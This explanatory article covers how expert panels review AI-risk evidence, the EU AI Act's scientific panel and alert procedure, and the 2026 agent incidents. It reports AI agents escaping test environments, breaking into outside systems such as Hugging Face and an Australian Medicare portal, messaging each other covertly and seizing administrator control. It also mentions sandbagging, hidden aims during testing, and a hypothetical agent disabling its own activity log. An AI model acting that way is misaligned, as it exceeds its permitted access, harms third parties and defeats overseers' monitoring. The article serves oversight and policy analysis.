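# How new evidence of AI risk is reviewed by technical panels before governing bodies act

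## Steps from a new finding to a decision

Before a government or company acts on new evidence that an AI system is dangerous, it often asks a technical panel of experts whether the evidence is sound. The evidence may come from a test inside the company that built the system, an outside researcher or an accident. The panel gives advice, but the power to delay a release, order a recall or change a rule lies with a governing body, which may be a regulator, a ministry, a meeting of treaty parties or a company's leadership.

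Governments set up technical reviews of this kind for medicines, food and industrial chemicals long before they needed them for AI. AI makes such reviews harder in two ways. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed survey of the research, points out that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major legislation takes years, and that developers know things about their own systems that nobody outside can see. The value of a review therefore depends a good deal on how long it takes and how reviewers get access to a company's records.

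### The sequence

The steps are much the same from field to field, although some procedures skip one or run two together.

The process begins when someone submits a finding. Submission matters because a conference paper can be correct and widely read without anyone being obliged to respond. Officials then check that the file identifies the product, describes the method and includes the data. If something is missing, they may send the file back or pause the review period until they receive it.

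Next, the technical panel assesses how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, and how certain both estimates are. A panel may do this without running experiments. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food, has no laboratories and produces no new research, according to its *Risk Assessment Vs Risk Management*. It analyses other people's findings, so its opinions are limited by gaps in their data.

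The panel turns its assessment into advice, which may be a written opinion, a recommendation or a formal warning, such as the "qualified alert" that the EU's scientific panel on AI can send to the European Commission. The governing body then decides what to do. The EU's review of food additives followed these steps. EU law required every additive approved before 2009 to be re-evaluated by 2020. The authorities chose which additives to review first, and EFSA assessed each one. The authorities then took one food colour off the market and lowered the permitted levels of three other additives.

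The last step is to review the decision, because it rests on what people knew on a particular date, and knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for regular outside inspection of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

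### Separating assessment from decision

Risk assessment means judging how likely and how severe a harm is, while risk management means deciding what to do about it. The US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) is the classic statement of this distinction. Congress ordered the report after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances, to learn whether to take the scientific work away from the regulators and whether a single organisation should do it for all of them.

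The committee divided risk assessment into four steps, with toxic chemicals in mind:

- Hazard identification: does the chemical cause this illness at all?
- Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of illness change with the amount of exposure?
- Exposure assessment: how much of the chemical do people actually encounter?
- Risk characterization: how large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain is the estimate?

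In risk management, regulators weigh the answers from risk assessment together with engineering, social, economic and political concerns. The committee asked regulators to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two activities but advised against putting them in separate organisations. A separate organisation would be less responsive to a regulator that needs an answer soon. Reorganising also would not produce new data, and the committee considered the shortage of data the basic problem. It preferred written assessments that give the reasons for each assumption, with timely review by independent scientists.

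The EU assigns risk assessment and risk management to separate bodies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) says it was set up in 2002 after a series of food crises. *Risk assessment vs risk management* (2014), an EFSA article in Food Safety News, says the split is meant to mark the line between science and politics. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) requires assessments to be independent, objective and transparent, and tells risk managers to consider other legitimate factors as well. International food standards, quoted in *Product, not process!*, also call for "functional separation" to protect the integrity of the science, make clear who does what and reduce conflicts of interest. For instance, EFSA assessed the danger of certain neonicotinoid insecticides to bees, and others decided to suspend their use. This separation lets critics of the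 suspension tell whether they disagree with the scientific assessment or the political decision.

D. Warner North, a member of the 1983 committee, argued in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that practice in health risk assessment may have gone too far in separating assessors from managers. The committee had wanted the two groups to talk to each other.

The standard objection to the split is that value judgements enter the assessment as well. Elliott (2019), in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, gives the example of safety factors. A toxicologist who knows what dose harms an animal has to allow for the possibility that people are more sensitive, and may divide the dose by 10, 100 or 1,000, but the evidence does not settle which number to use. A large factor favours public health and a small one favours economic development,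 whatever the toxicologist intends. Setting the scope of a study involves a similar choice. *The Role of Cumulative Risk Assessment in Decisions about Environmental Justice* describes how people living near obvious pollution complained that assessors had looked too narrowly and missed the combined effect of many exposures.

The 1983 committee used the term "risk assessment policy" for choices that arise inside an assessment and that science alone cannot settle, and it recommended guidelines to fix them in advance. The National Research Council's *Sustainability and the U.S. EPA* (2011) describes such guidelines as a way to keep analyses consistent and protect the results from manipulation. Under the international food standards, managers set this policy before the assessment, in consultation with the assessors. Elliott would add openness about the judgements and a hearing for the people they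 affect, though he concedes that nobody can disclose every judgement.

A panel can try to avoid such choices by drawing no conclusions beyond its evidence. *Discussion on the boundary of risk assessment and risk management* discusses a 2011 case in which Japan's Food Safety Commission did this. The commission concluded that an extra cumulative radiation dose above about 100 millisieverts could raise health risks, and that it could not assess smaller doses. One public comment called the result "merely a data trove". The result gives little help to an official who has to set a limit below 100 millisieverts.

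The objection is right that no panel is free of values, but it is a much weaker argument against separate roles. Someone who has to defend a product launch or a ministry's budget has a reason to skew the assessment that an independent assessor lacks, whatever other reasons the assessor may have.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose hospitals use an AI agent to order supplies, and a researcher reports that the agent sometimes switches off its own activity log. The panel estimates a 30% chance that the fault is real and a 70% chance that the test setup produced it. Repeating the test takes three months, and suspending the agent for that time costs the hospitals €10 million. Leaving it running costs €100 million if the fault is real and nothing if it isn't. The governing body may be acting on a false alarm (a false positive) if it suspends the agent, or ignoring a real fault (a false negative)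 if it waits.

With these invented figures, waiting costs €30 million on average (30% of €100 million), while suspension costs €10 million. Suspension is cheaper whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 10%. A panel that reports only what it is 95% sure of would not have reported this fault, even though the 30% chance that it was real is three times that threshold.

The panel could report the 30% and leave the threshold to the governing body, but this only partly helps, because earlier judgements, such as the choice of safety factor, affect the 30% itself. The consequences of a mistake are also harder to estimate than in the example, since a false alarm can make people less likely to believe a later, true one. Elliott recalls the climate scientist James Hansen, who told the US Congress in June 1988 that he had "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was behind the warming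 already observed. Some colleagues objected, and one feared that policy could be derailed if the next ten years brought no further warming.

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Early action may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. People disagree about how much evidence governments should require, and in the meantime companies have had to decide for themselves how to act. In 2025, several companies' pre-release tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted on that possibility by releasing the models with additional safeguards, which was a milder step than holding them back.

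### Six questions about any procedure

Two procedures with the same steps can still work very differently. The differences come out in the answers to six questions.

1. Who may submit evidence? The answer may be anyone at all, or only the company and a few named bodies.
2. Who reviews it? This includes who appoints and pays the reviewers, and what ties they have to the company.
3. What standard of evidence applies? That is, how strong must a finding be before the panel may raise it or the governing body may act on it? The two thresholds need not be equal.
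4. What are the time limits? A time limit is the period a rule allows for a step, including any provision that suspends it while information is missing.
5. What is the default? If the time limit passes without a decision, the product may stay on sale, or it may have to stay off the market.
6. How do reviewers obtain evidence that a private company holds? They may have to ask for it, sign a contract for it, or use a legal power to demand it.

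Whether a product can be sold during a review determines who gains from delay. If it stays on sale until somebody decides otherwise, its maker has little reason to hurry with a missing document, whereas a maker that has to wait for approval has a strong reason to supply it quickly.

### Kinds of evidence about AI risk

A capability test sets a model a task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and scores the result. Developers normally hold the full results. Some are also held by external evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a model or review the developer's evidence. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists the UK's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, all of which depend on access that developers grant voluntarily. An outsider can repeat a test on a publicly available model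 if the tester has published the tasks and the method. Repeating a test on an unreleased model requires the developer's permission, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public.

A model that passes such a test has the capability, but a model that fails may have it too. Current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and experimenters have seen models do worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that these tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. In the 1983 committee's terms, they belong to hazard identification. They do not show how many people with bad intentions can get access to the model, or what would stop them.

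Incident logs record what a system did in a real event, including the commands it ran, the messages it sent and the files it opened. The developer or the business using the system normally holds them. The public gets summaries, which collections such as the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC gather (*RiskLens*, 2026). Nobody can repeat an incident, so an outsider can at best re-examine the record, if given access. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, separates harm that happened from harm that someone only showed to be possible. It gives no failure rates because public disclosures do not include how much the systems were used, and without that figure readers cannot tell ten failures in a thousand uses from ten in a billion.

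In experiments on model behaviour, researchers put a model in a contrived situation and watch what it does. They might give it a goal that conflicts with its instructions and see whether it resorts to blackmail. Academics, evaluators and developers all run these experiments, and whoever runs one holds the data. This kind of evidence is the easiest for outsiders to reproduce, provided that the model is available and the researchers publish their materials. However, the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

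Experiments that look inside a model are harder to repeat. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple classifiers, reading a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-positive rate. The researchers needed the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its internal signals, which independent verifiers do not get under current rules. Without that access, verifiers cannot distinguish a model that hides an aim during testing from one that never had it. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check or if the evidence offered does not support the claim, though a fragile claim may still be true.

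Studies of misuse look at how people use AI systems for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The best records are users' requests, which the company running the service holds. The evidence that Bengio and colleagues report on AI in real cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. Outsiders without the account records cannot repeat such a study and have to trust the company about which cases it left out.

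Outside reviewers therefore work mostly from public material. Brundage and colleagues find that when a developer opens its records, it usually does so under an individually negotiated contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and that it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the review. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, were negotiating such terms with evaluators who would work inside the companies. According to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

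Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Another person told Reuters that what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

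## The European Union's AI scientific panel

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the legal power to demand documents about a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products), to test the model and to require changes to it. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work and has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Article 68 of the Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and warn it about dangerous models.

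*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) called the panel one of Europe's most influential digital governance bodies before it had any members. Its influence is indirect, however. The panel cannot give orders to companies, and it needs the AI Office's agreement to see their confidential documents.

### The 60 members

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts through an open call and appoints them for renewable two-year terms. At least four fifths must be nationals of EU or other European Economic Area (EEA) countries, with no more than three from any one of these countries.

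The European Commission took more than a year to recruit the panel. The regulation came into force in March 2025 and the call for experts closed that September, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission announced the appointments in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) on 1 June 2026, two months before the enforcement powers began.

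The European Commission publishes the members' names and nationalities. All 27 EU countries have at least one member, and 49 of the 60 members are EU or EEA nationals, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, and Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Most members work at universities. The rest work for bodies linked to the public sector, independent research organisations or civil society. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

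Members may start work on an alert at any time, but the European Commission's 2025 regulation provides a fee only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who work on an unrequested alert can claim travel expenses but no pay.

### Independence from AI companies

During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that "could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". They must also declare any interest that someone could reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission publishes these declarations. A member may therefore have to declare an interest without having to leave the panel.

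This difference matters for members who work for external evaluators of AI models, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI. Working for an evaluator does not breach the prohibition, because an evaluator is not a provider of AI models. If the evaluator has a contract with a developer, the panel member is not personally a party to it, so on a narrow reading the member may serve. The member still has an interest to declare, because an evaluator that angers a developer may lose access to the developer's next model, and a founder has more to lose from that than a junior researcher.

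A published declaration can reveal such a tie, and the panel's secretariat is the first to judge whether it could affect the member's independence. The AI Office runs the secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, and can dismiss a member who breaks the rules. The Commission must also consider conflicts of interest when it assigns members to a task, so it can avoid assigning an evaluator's employee to a case that involves one of the evaluator's clients. The 2025 regulation has no equivalent rule for votes on alerts, though the panel can add one in its rules of procedure.

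The Commission applies a more demanding test to the outside experts it hires to examine a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and what contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator's contracts would clearly count. The Commission may choose panel members for these examinations without a separate call, but they face the same test.

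The looser rule has some justification because few people know how to test the most capable models, and many of those who do have worked with the companies that make them. A panel without them would know less, and one conflicted member has only one of 60 votes. The argument is weaker for the three members who handle a company's confidential documents, since their reading of those documents may determine how everyone else votes.

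### Grounds for a qualified alert

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm in the EU that arises from the most capable models.

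The first ground would cover a finding that a widely sold model can break into the software of many European hospitals. It would probably not cover a fault that harms a single customer, or a general worry that models are improving too fast, because that risk is not concrete. The second ground concerns classification. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure. Once a model is in this class, its provider has to assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft or attack. The panel could therefore send an alert about a model that has harmed nobody if its provider has wrongly left it out of the class.

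"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence. A panel that sees a 30% chance of a serious fault could reasonably say that it suspects one. The panel must give the facts and its reasons in the alert, but it does not have to prove that the provider broke a rule.

An alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. In a normal vote, abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting against the alert, and a full panel that voted 30 in favour and five against would not issue it. The European Commission's 2025 regulation also lets the panel adopt rules for a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline, so staying silent has the effect of supporting it.

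The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it wants to use them, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. At any time before its decision, it may ask the panel for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel provides it. Read literally, this rule means that if the AI Office asks a question on day 13, it gets another two weeks after the panel answers. The regulation does not limit the number of questions.

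The AI Office needs a rule like this because it cannot sensibly decide on an alert whose main test result is missing. But the model stays on sale during the wait, so people remain exposed to the risk. The regulation also sets no consequence for a missed deadline. If two weeks pass without a decision, the alert neither succeeds nor lapses, and the provider has no new duty.

The AI Office can close an alert fairly easily. It must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company documents, but the provision on alerts doesn't require it to give reasons or allow the panel to appeal. The public might not hear about the alert at all. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but the list of documents it must publish does not mention alerts by name.

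### How the panel obtains company evidence

The panel can work from published research. If at least three members ask for a hearing, the chair may have the secretariat organise one with people from outside the panel. The panel can obtain a provider's internal records only through the AI Office.

A request for a company's records must come from a rapporteur, the panel member whom officials have appointed to lead a particular task. One third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, must support it. The rapporteur has to show that the task cannot proceed without the material and that the request covers no more than necessary. This can be difficult if the rapporteur does not know which records the company keeps. A request for "all test logs" may look excessive, but a narrower one may miss the relevant log.

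The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets. As with alerts, the period starts only when the request is complete. If the AI Office agrees, it may, but need not, prepare a formal request for information, which the Commission sends to the provider. If it refuses, it must tell the panel why. It also reports regularly to the AI Board on the requests it has received and its decisions, so member states can notice a pattern of refusals.

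Only the rapporteur and the contributors (normally two) may read the documents, through a secure channel and for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and explain how the group will protect them. The AI Office can still deny access if it foresees a security or confidentiality problem.

The small group makes leaks less likely, but it means that most members vote on an alert without having seen the documents. Even if all three readers vote in favour, 28 of the 31 votes needed must come from members who rely on the readers' account. The readers' duty of confidentiality may restrict what they can pass on.

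The arrangement also gives the AI Office a good deal of control over its own adviser. The Commission chooses the members and assigns them to tasks, and the AI Office decides whether they see company records. This closeness can speed up advice, as the 1983 US committee on risk assessment argued. But if the AI Office is reluctant to confront a large company, it could refuse to share documents that might justify an alert. Members could then vote only on the evidence they already have.

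People outside the panel have other routes to the AI Office, but each is narrow. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers and contractors. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain if it suspects the model's provider of breaching its duties. The general complaints tool does not cover breaches of those duties. None of these channels therefore suits an academic who finds a dangerous ability in a model well, and the 2025 regulation gives her no right to an answer if she writes to the panel.

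### The Commission's own powers

The Commission can investigate without waiting for an alert from the panel. It can start by formally requesting documents or answers under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. If the replies are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert.

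Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before it asks for measures to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern", a much higher standard than the suspicion that justifies an alert.

The European Commission's 2026 regulation, which took effect on 10 August, allows evaluators to go well beyond the version of a model that customers use. The Commission can demand:

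- the source code and the model's weights
- access to the computers that run the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is working
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work, so that the provider cannot see which tests they are running and prepare for them. With this access, evaluators could look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The Commission sets the deadline for the provider to grant access.

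In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds, at first sight, that the provider has infringed the Act. If a model is dangerous but its provider appears to have followed every rule, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

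Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider can also see the Commission's file, except for confidential information and internal documents, including the scientific panel's. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time before the EU's Court of Justice.

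Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a single penalty.

### An invented alert from start to finish

Suppose the hospital agent that switches off its own activity log runs on a general-purpose model sold throughout the EU. A researcher finds the same behaviour in other products built on that model and writes to a member of the panel. The calendar below shows how the case might go. The dates are invented, but the time limits come from the two regulations.

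| Day | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends in her results | None |
| 10 | The Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors | None |
| 17 | With the support of 20 of 60 members, the rapporteur asks for the provider's test logs | None |
| 27 | The AI Office asks why the panel needs the complete logs | Within the first two weeks |
| 34 | The rapporteur answers, which completes the request | None |
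| 48 | The AI Office agrees | Two weeks from day 34 |
| 55 | The Commission sends the provider a request for information | None |
| 83 | The provider hands over the logs | The Commission chooses a deadline |
| 97 | The three members finish reading | No fixed number of days |
| 104 | 31 of 60 members vote for an alert | None |
| 114 | The AI Office asks for details of one test | Within the first two weeks |
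| 121 | The panel answers, which completes the alert | None |
| 135 | The AI Office informs the AI Board and starts an evaluation | Two weeks from day 121 |
| 195 | After testing the model, the Commission opens proceedings and sends preliminary findings | None |
| 216 | The provider replies | At least 21 days |
| Later | The Commission decides whether to impose a fine | Five years, with extensions |

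The case takes 135 days to reach the AI Office's decision on the alert, and the hospitals keep using the agent throughout. A two-week limit applies on 48 of those days. Neither regulation sets a limit in days for the other 87, although the panel's rules of procedure may set deadlines for its own members.

The panel could save a lot of time by issuing an alert without the logs. If 31 members found the researcher's results convincing enough to raise a suspicion, they could vote on day 17 and have a decision by day 31. The Commission could then demand the logs itself. However, the AI Office might decide the alert contains too little evidence and close it. It is also much easier to find 20 members who want to see more evidence than 31 who are ready to issue a warning. If only those 20 voted for an alert on day 17, it would fall 11 votes short.

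### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The panel's first real case began in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before going public, according to a Reuters report cited by Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

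Press reports give different dates for that follow-up, mainly because the Commission sent more than one set of questions. Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time.

The date of 9 October is the day OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly named. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), published online that day, reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) attributes the names to an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. Several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

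The panel held a special meeting on the same day to discuss the loss-of-control incidents (events in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set). The agenda also covered whether people can still monitor new models and whether AI is beginning to improve itself. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the members that the first requests had gone to providers worldwide of the most advanced models. One topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

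Both companies had answered the earlier requests, and on Friday 6 November the AI Office sent them further, specific questions about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen gave this account to journalists in Lisbon the following week, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

The best-supported date for the specific questions is 6 November, because Virkkunen's account is first-hand and agrees with the Commission's statement that the panel contributed questions after its October meeting. Not every report fits this sequence. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) already described an investigation into the incidents, and unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission had asked about them that month. The August requests had already touched on the same subject by asking about containment.

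The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the questions the panel contributed to. The two companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The Commission also wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

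By then 99 days had passed since Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July. Virkkunen told the journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but did not have an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal power to demand records is of limited use if the company never noticed the event or kept no record of it.

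The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office reported on its enforcement work, and the members discussed what to examine first in areas such as cyber risk, manipulation, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. No qualified alert appears in the Commission's accounts of this meeting and the one in October, or in the press coverage. The panel has probably not issued one, although the Commission might not have announced it. An alert would have added little in this case, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents and could question the companies on its own authority. An alert is more likely to matter when the panel discovers a risk that officials have missed or decided not to pursue.

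In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This does not contradict the sources, who were describing what the Commission planned to do next.

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, The Future Society and other campaign groups call for the Commission to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the EU needs to be able to check what companies declare about themselves, including their test results and how much computing power they use.

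### Whether the Act covers models under test

The agents broke out during tests, and the Act has an exemption for research. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU maintains its rules are sufficient for increasingly capable models, but that legal experts doubt its powers extend this far. If proceedings follow, the companies may first argue that the Act did not apply.

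The lawyers quoted by Constantin think the exemption puts testing outside the Act, and the text supports them well. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before a provider places them on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. These exclusions have a sensible purpose, because a laboratory may build and discard many prototypes, and fully regulating each one would slow research that may never lead to a product.

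Bloomberg's sources said the Act could apply because the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 offers some support for this argument, since it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. That word would be hard to explain if everything before release were exempt. The companies could answer that the duty applies only to a model already on the market and requires its provider to look back at how it was developed.

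The Commission might also point out that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and that the agents reached real organisations' systems. This argument is weaker because the Act defines such a test as one that a developer carries out outside the laboratory to gather data, and these developers meant the agents to stay inside.

The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a provider places a model on the market, so a company would find it hard to rely on it for a test of a model that customers could already use. Anthropic's disclosure concerned three models, and the exemption might cover some of them and not others. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to show that the provider had failed in a duty attached to something it already sold. The Commission's questions of 6 November allow for that approach because they cover the companies' risk assessment and security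 practices in general.

The Commission may also have difficulty penalising the breaches, which took place earlier in the summer, before its enforcement powers began on 2 August. It may have a firmer basis for acting on how the companies contain their models now.

The same dispute affects the panel, which can issue alerts only about general-purpose AI models. A provider could object that an unreleased prototype does not meet the definition. If the provider is right, the panel has no formal way to warn about a company's most capable system until the company puts it on sale. If either company were fined, the question could reach the Court of Justice, whose interpretation would bind the Commission in later cases.

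## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the evidence the companies held

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and opening files or web pages. Between April and July 2026, agents from at least three developers got into other organisations' computer systems. A victim's logs record what happened on its own systems, but only the developer has the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and records of its other activity. Outside experts therefore had to wait for the developer to notice the incident and decide to share what it knew.

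### Dates and delays

Dashes mark missing information.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the victim or a government | When the public learned | Who found it | Delay from first access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face found the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its agents | 9 days to OpenAI's notice, 10 to its public statement |
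| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | OpenAI, in a later review | 84 days to the notice, 97 to the public |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | — | Before 30 July (European Commission) | 30 July | — | 91 to 120 days to the public, if the first breach was in April |
| Meta | — | — | — | August | — | — |
| Google and three companies | May | — | — | By late September | — | — |

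Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, caught the attack without help from OpenAI. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It reported the attack to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

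OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what the company did in those five days. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, which staff did not yet connect with Hugging Face. They made the connection the next day, when both companies' investigations turned out to have found the same leaked credentials and the same outside account.

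The nine days are counted from the attack, but OpenAI had received warnings before that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several and failed to act on them. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other in a shared software library and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the library. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later, about 46 days after the team first saw the agents' activity.

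OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not recognise the importance of the agents' messages at the time. One team had evidence that another needed, so the problem of submission that outside researchers face also arose within a single company. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, whereas on 27 June the test continued.

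The Medicare case took far longer. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent got in on 18 June and OpenAI gave notice on 10 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Those dates are 84 days apart, but the first is a US date and the second an Australian one. In Australian time, the agent got in early on 19 June, 83 days before the notice.

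Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the rest of the timeline from documents that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Albanese's announcement came 97 days after the access. OpenAI took up to 55 of those days to discover the incident and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took the last 13 to announce it.

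The government was slow for a different reason. OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia's staff checked once a day. They opened it about 36 hours after it arrived. An earlier email would have helped, but it would have gone to the same mailbox. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the impact as "low". The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard the same day, when a minister's aide asked whether anyone had told the institute and added that people would want to know when it was told.

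The other three cases are harder to judge. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian-language news site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's tests began a month earlier. Meta disclosed its case in August.

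The most useful missing date is when each company first learned of its incident. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether a long delay came from poor monitoring or from a decision to wait. A legal deadline for reporting can shorten a deliberate wait but does little about delays from poor monitoring, because the deadline is usually counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

### The records METR and Redwood Research saw

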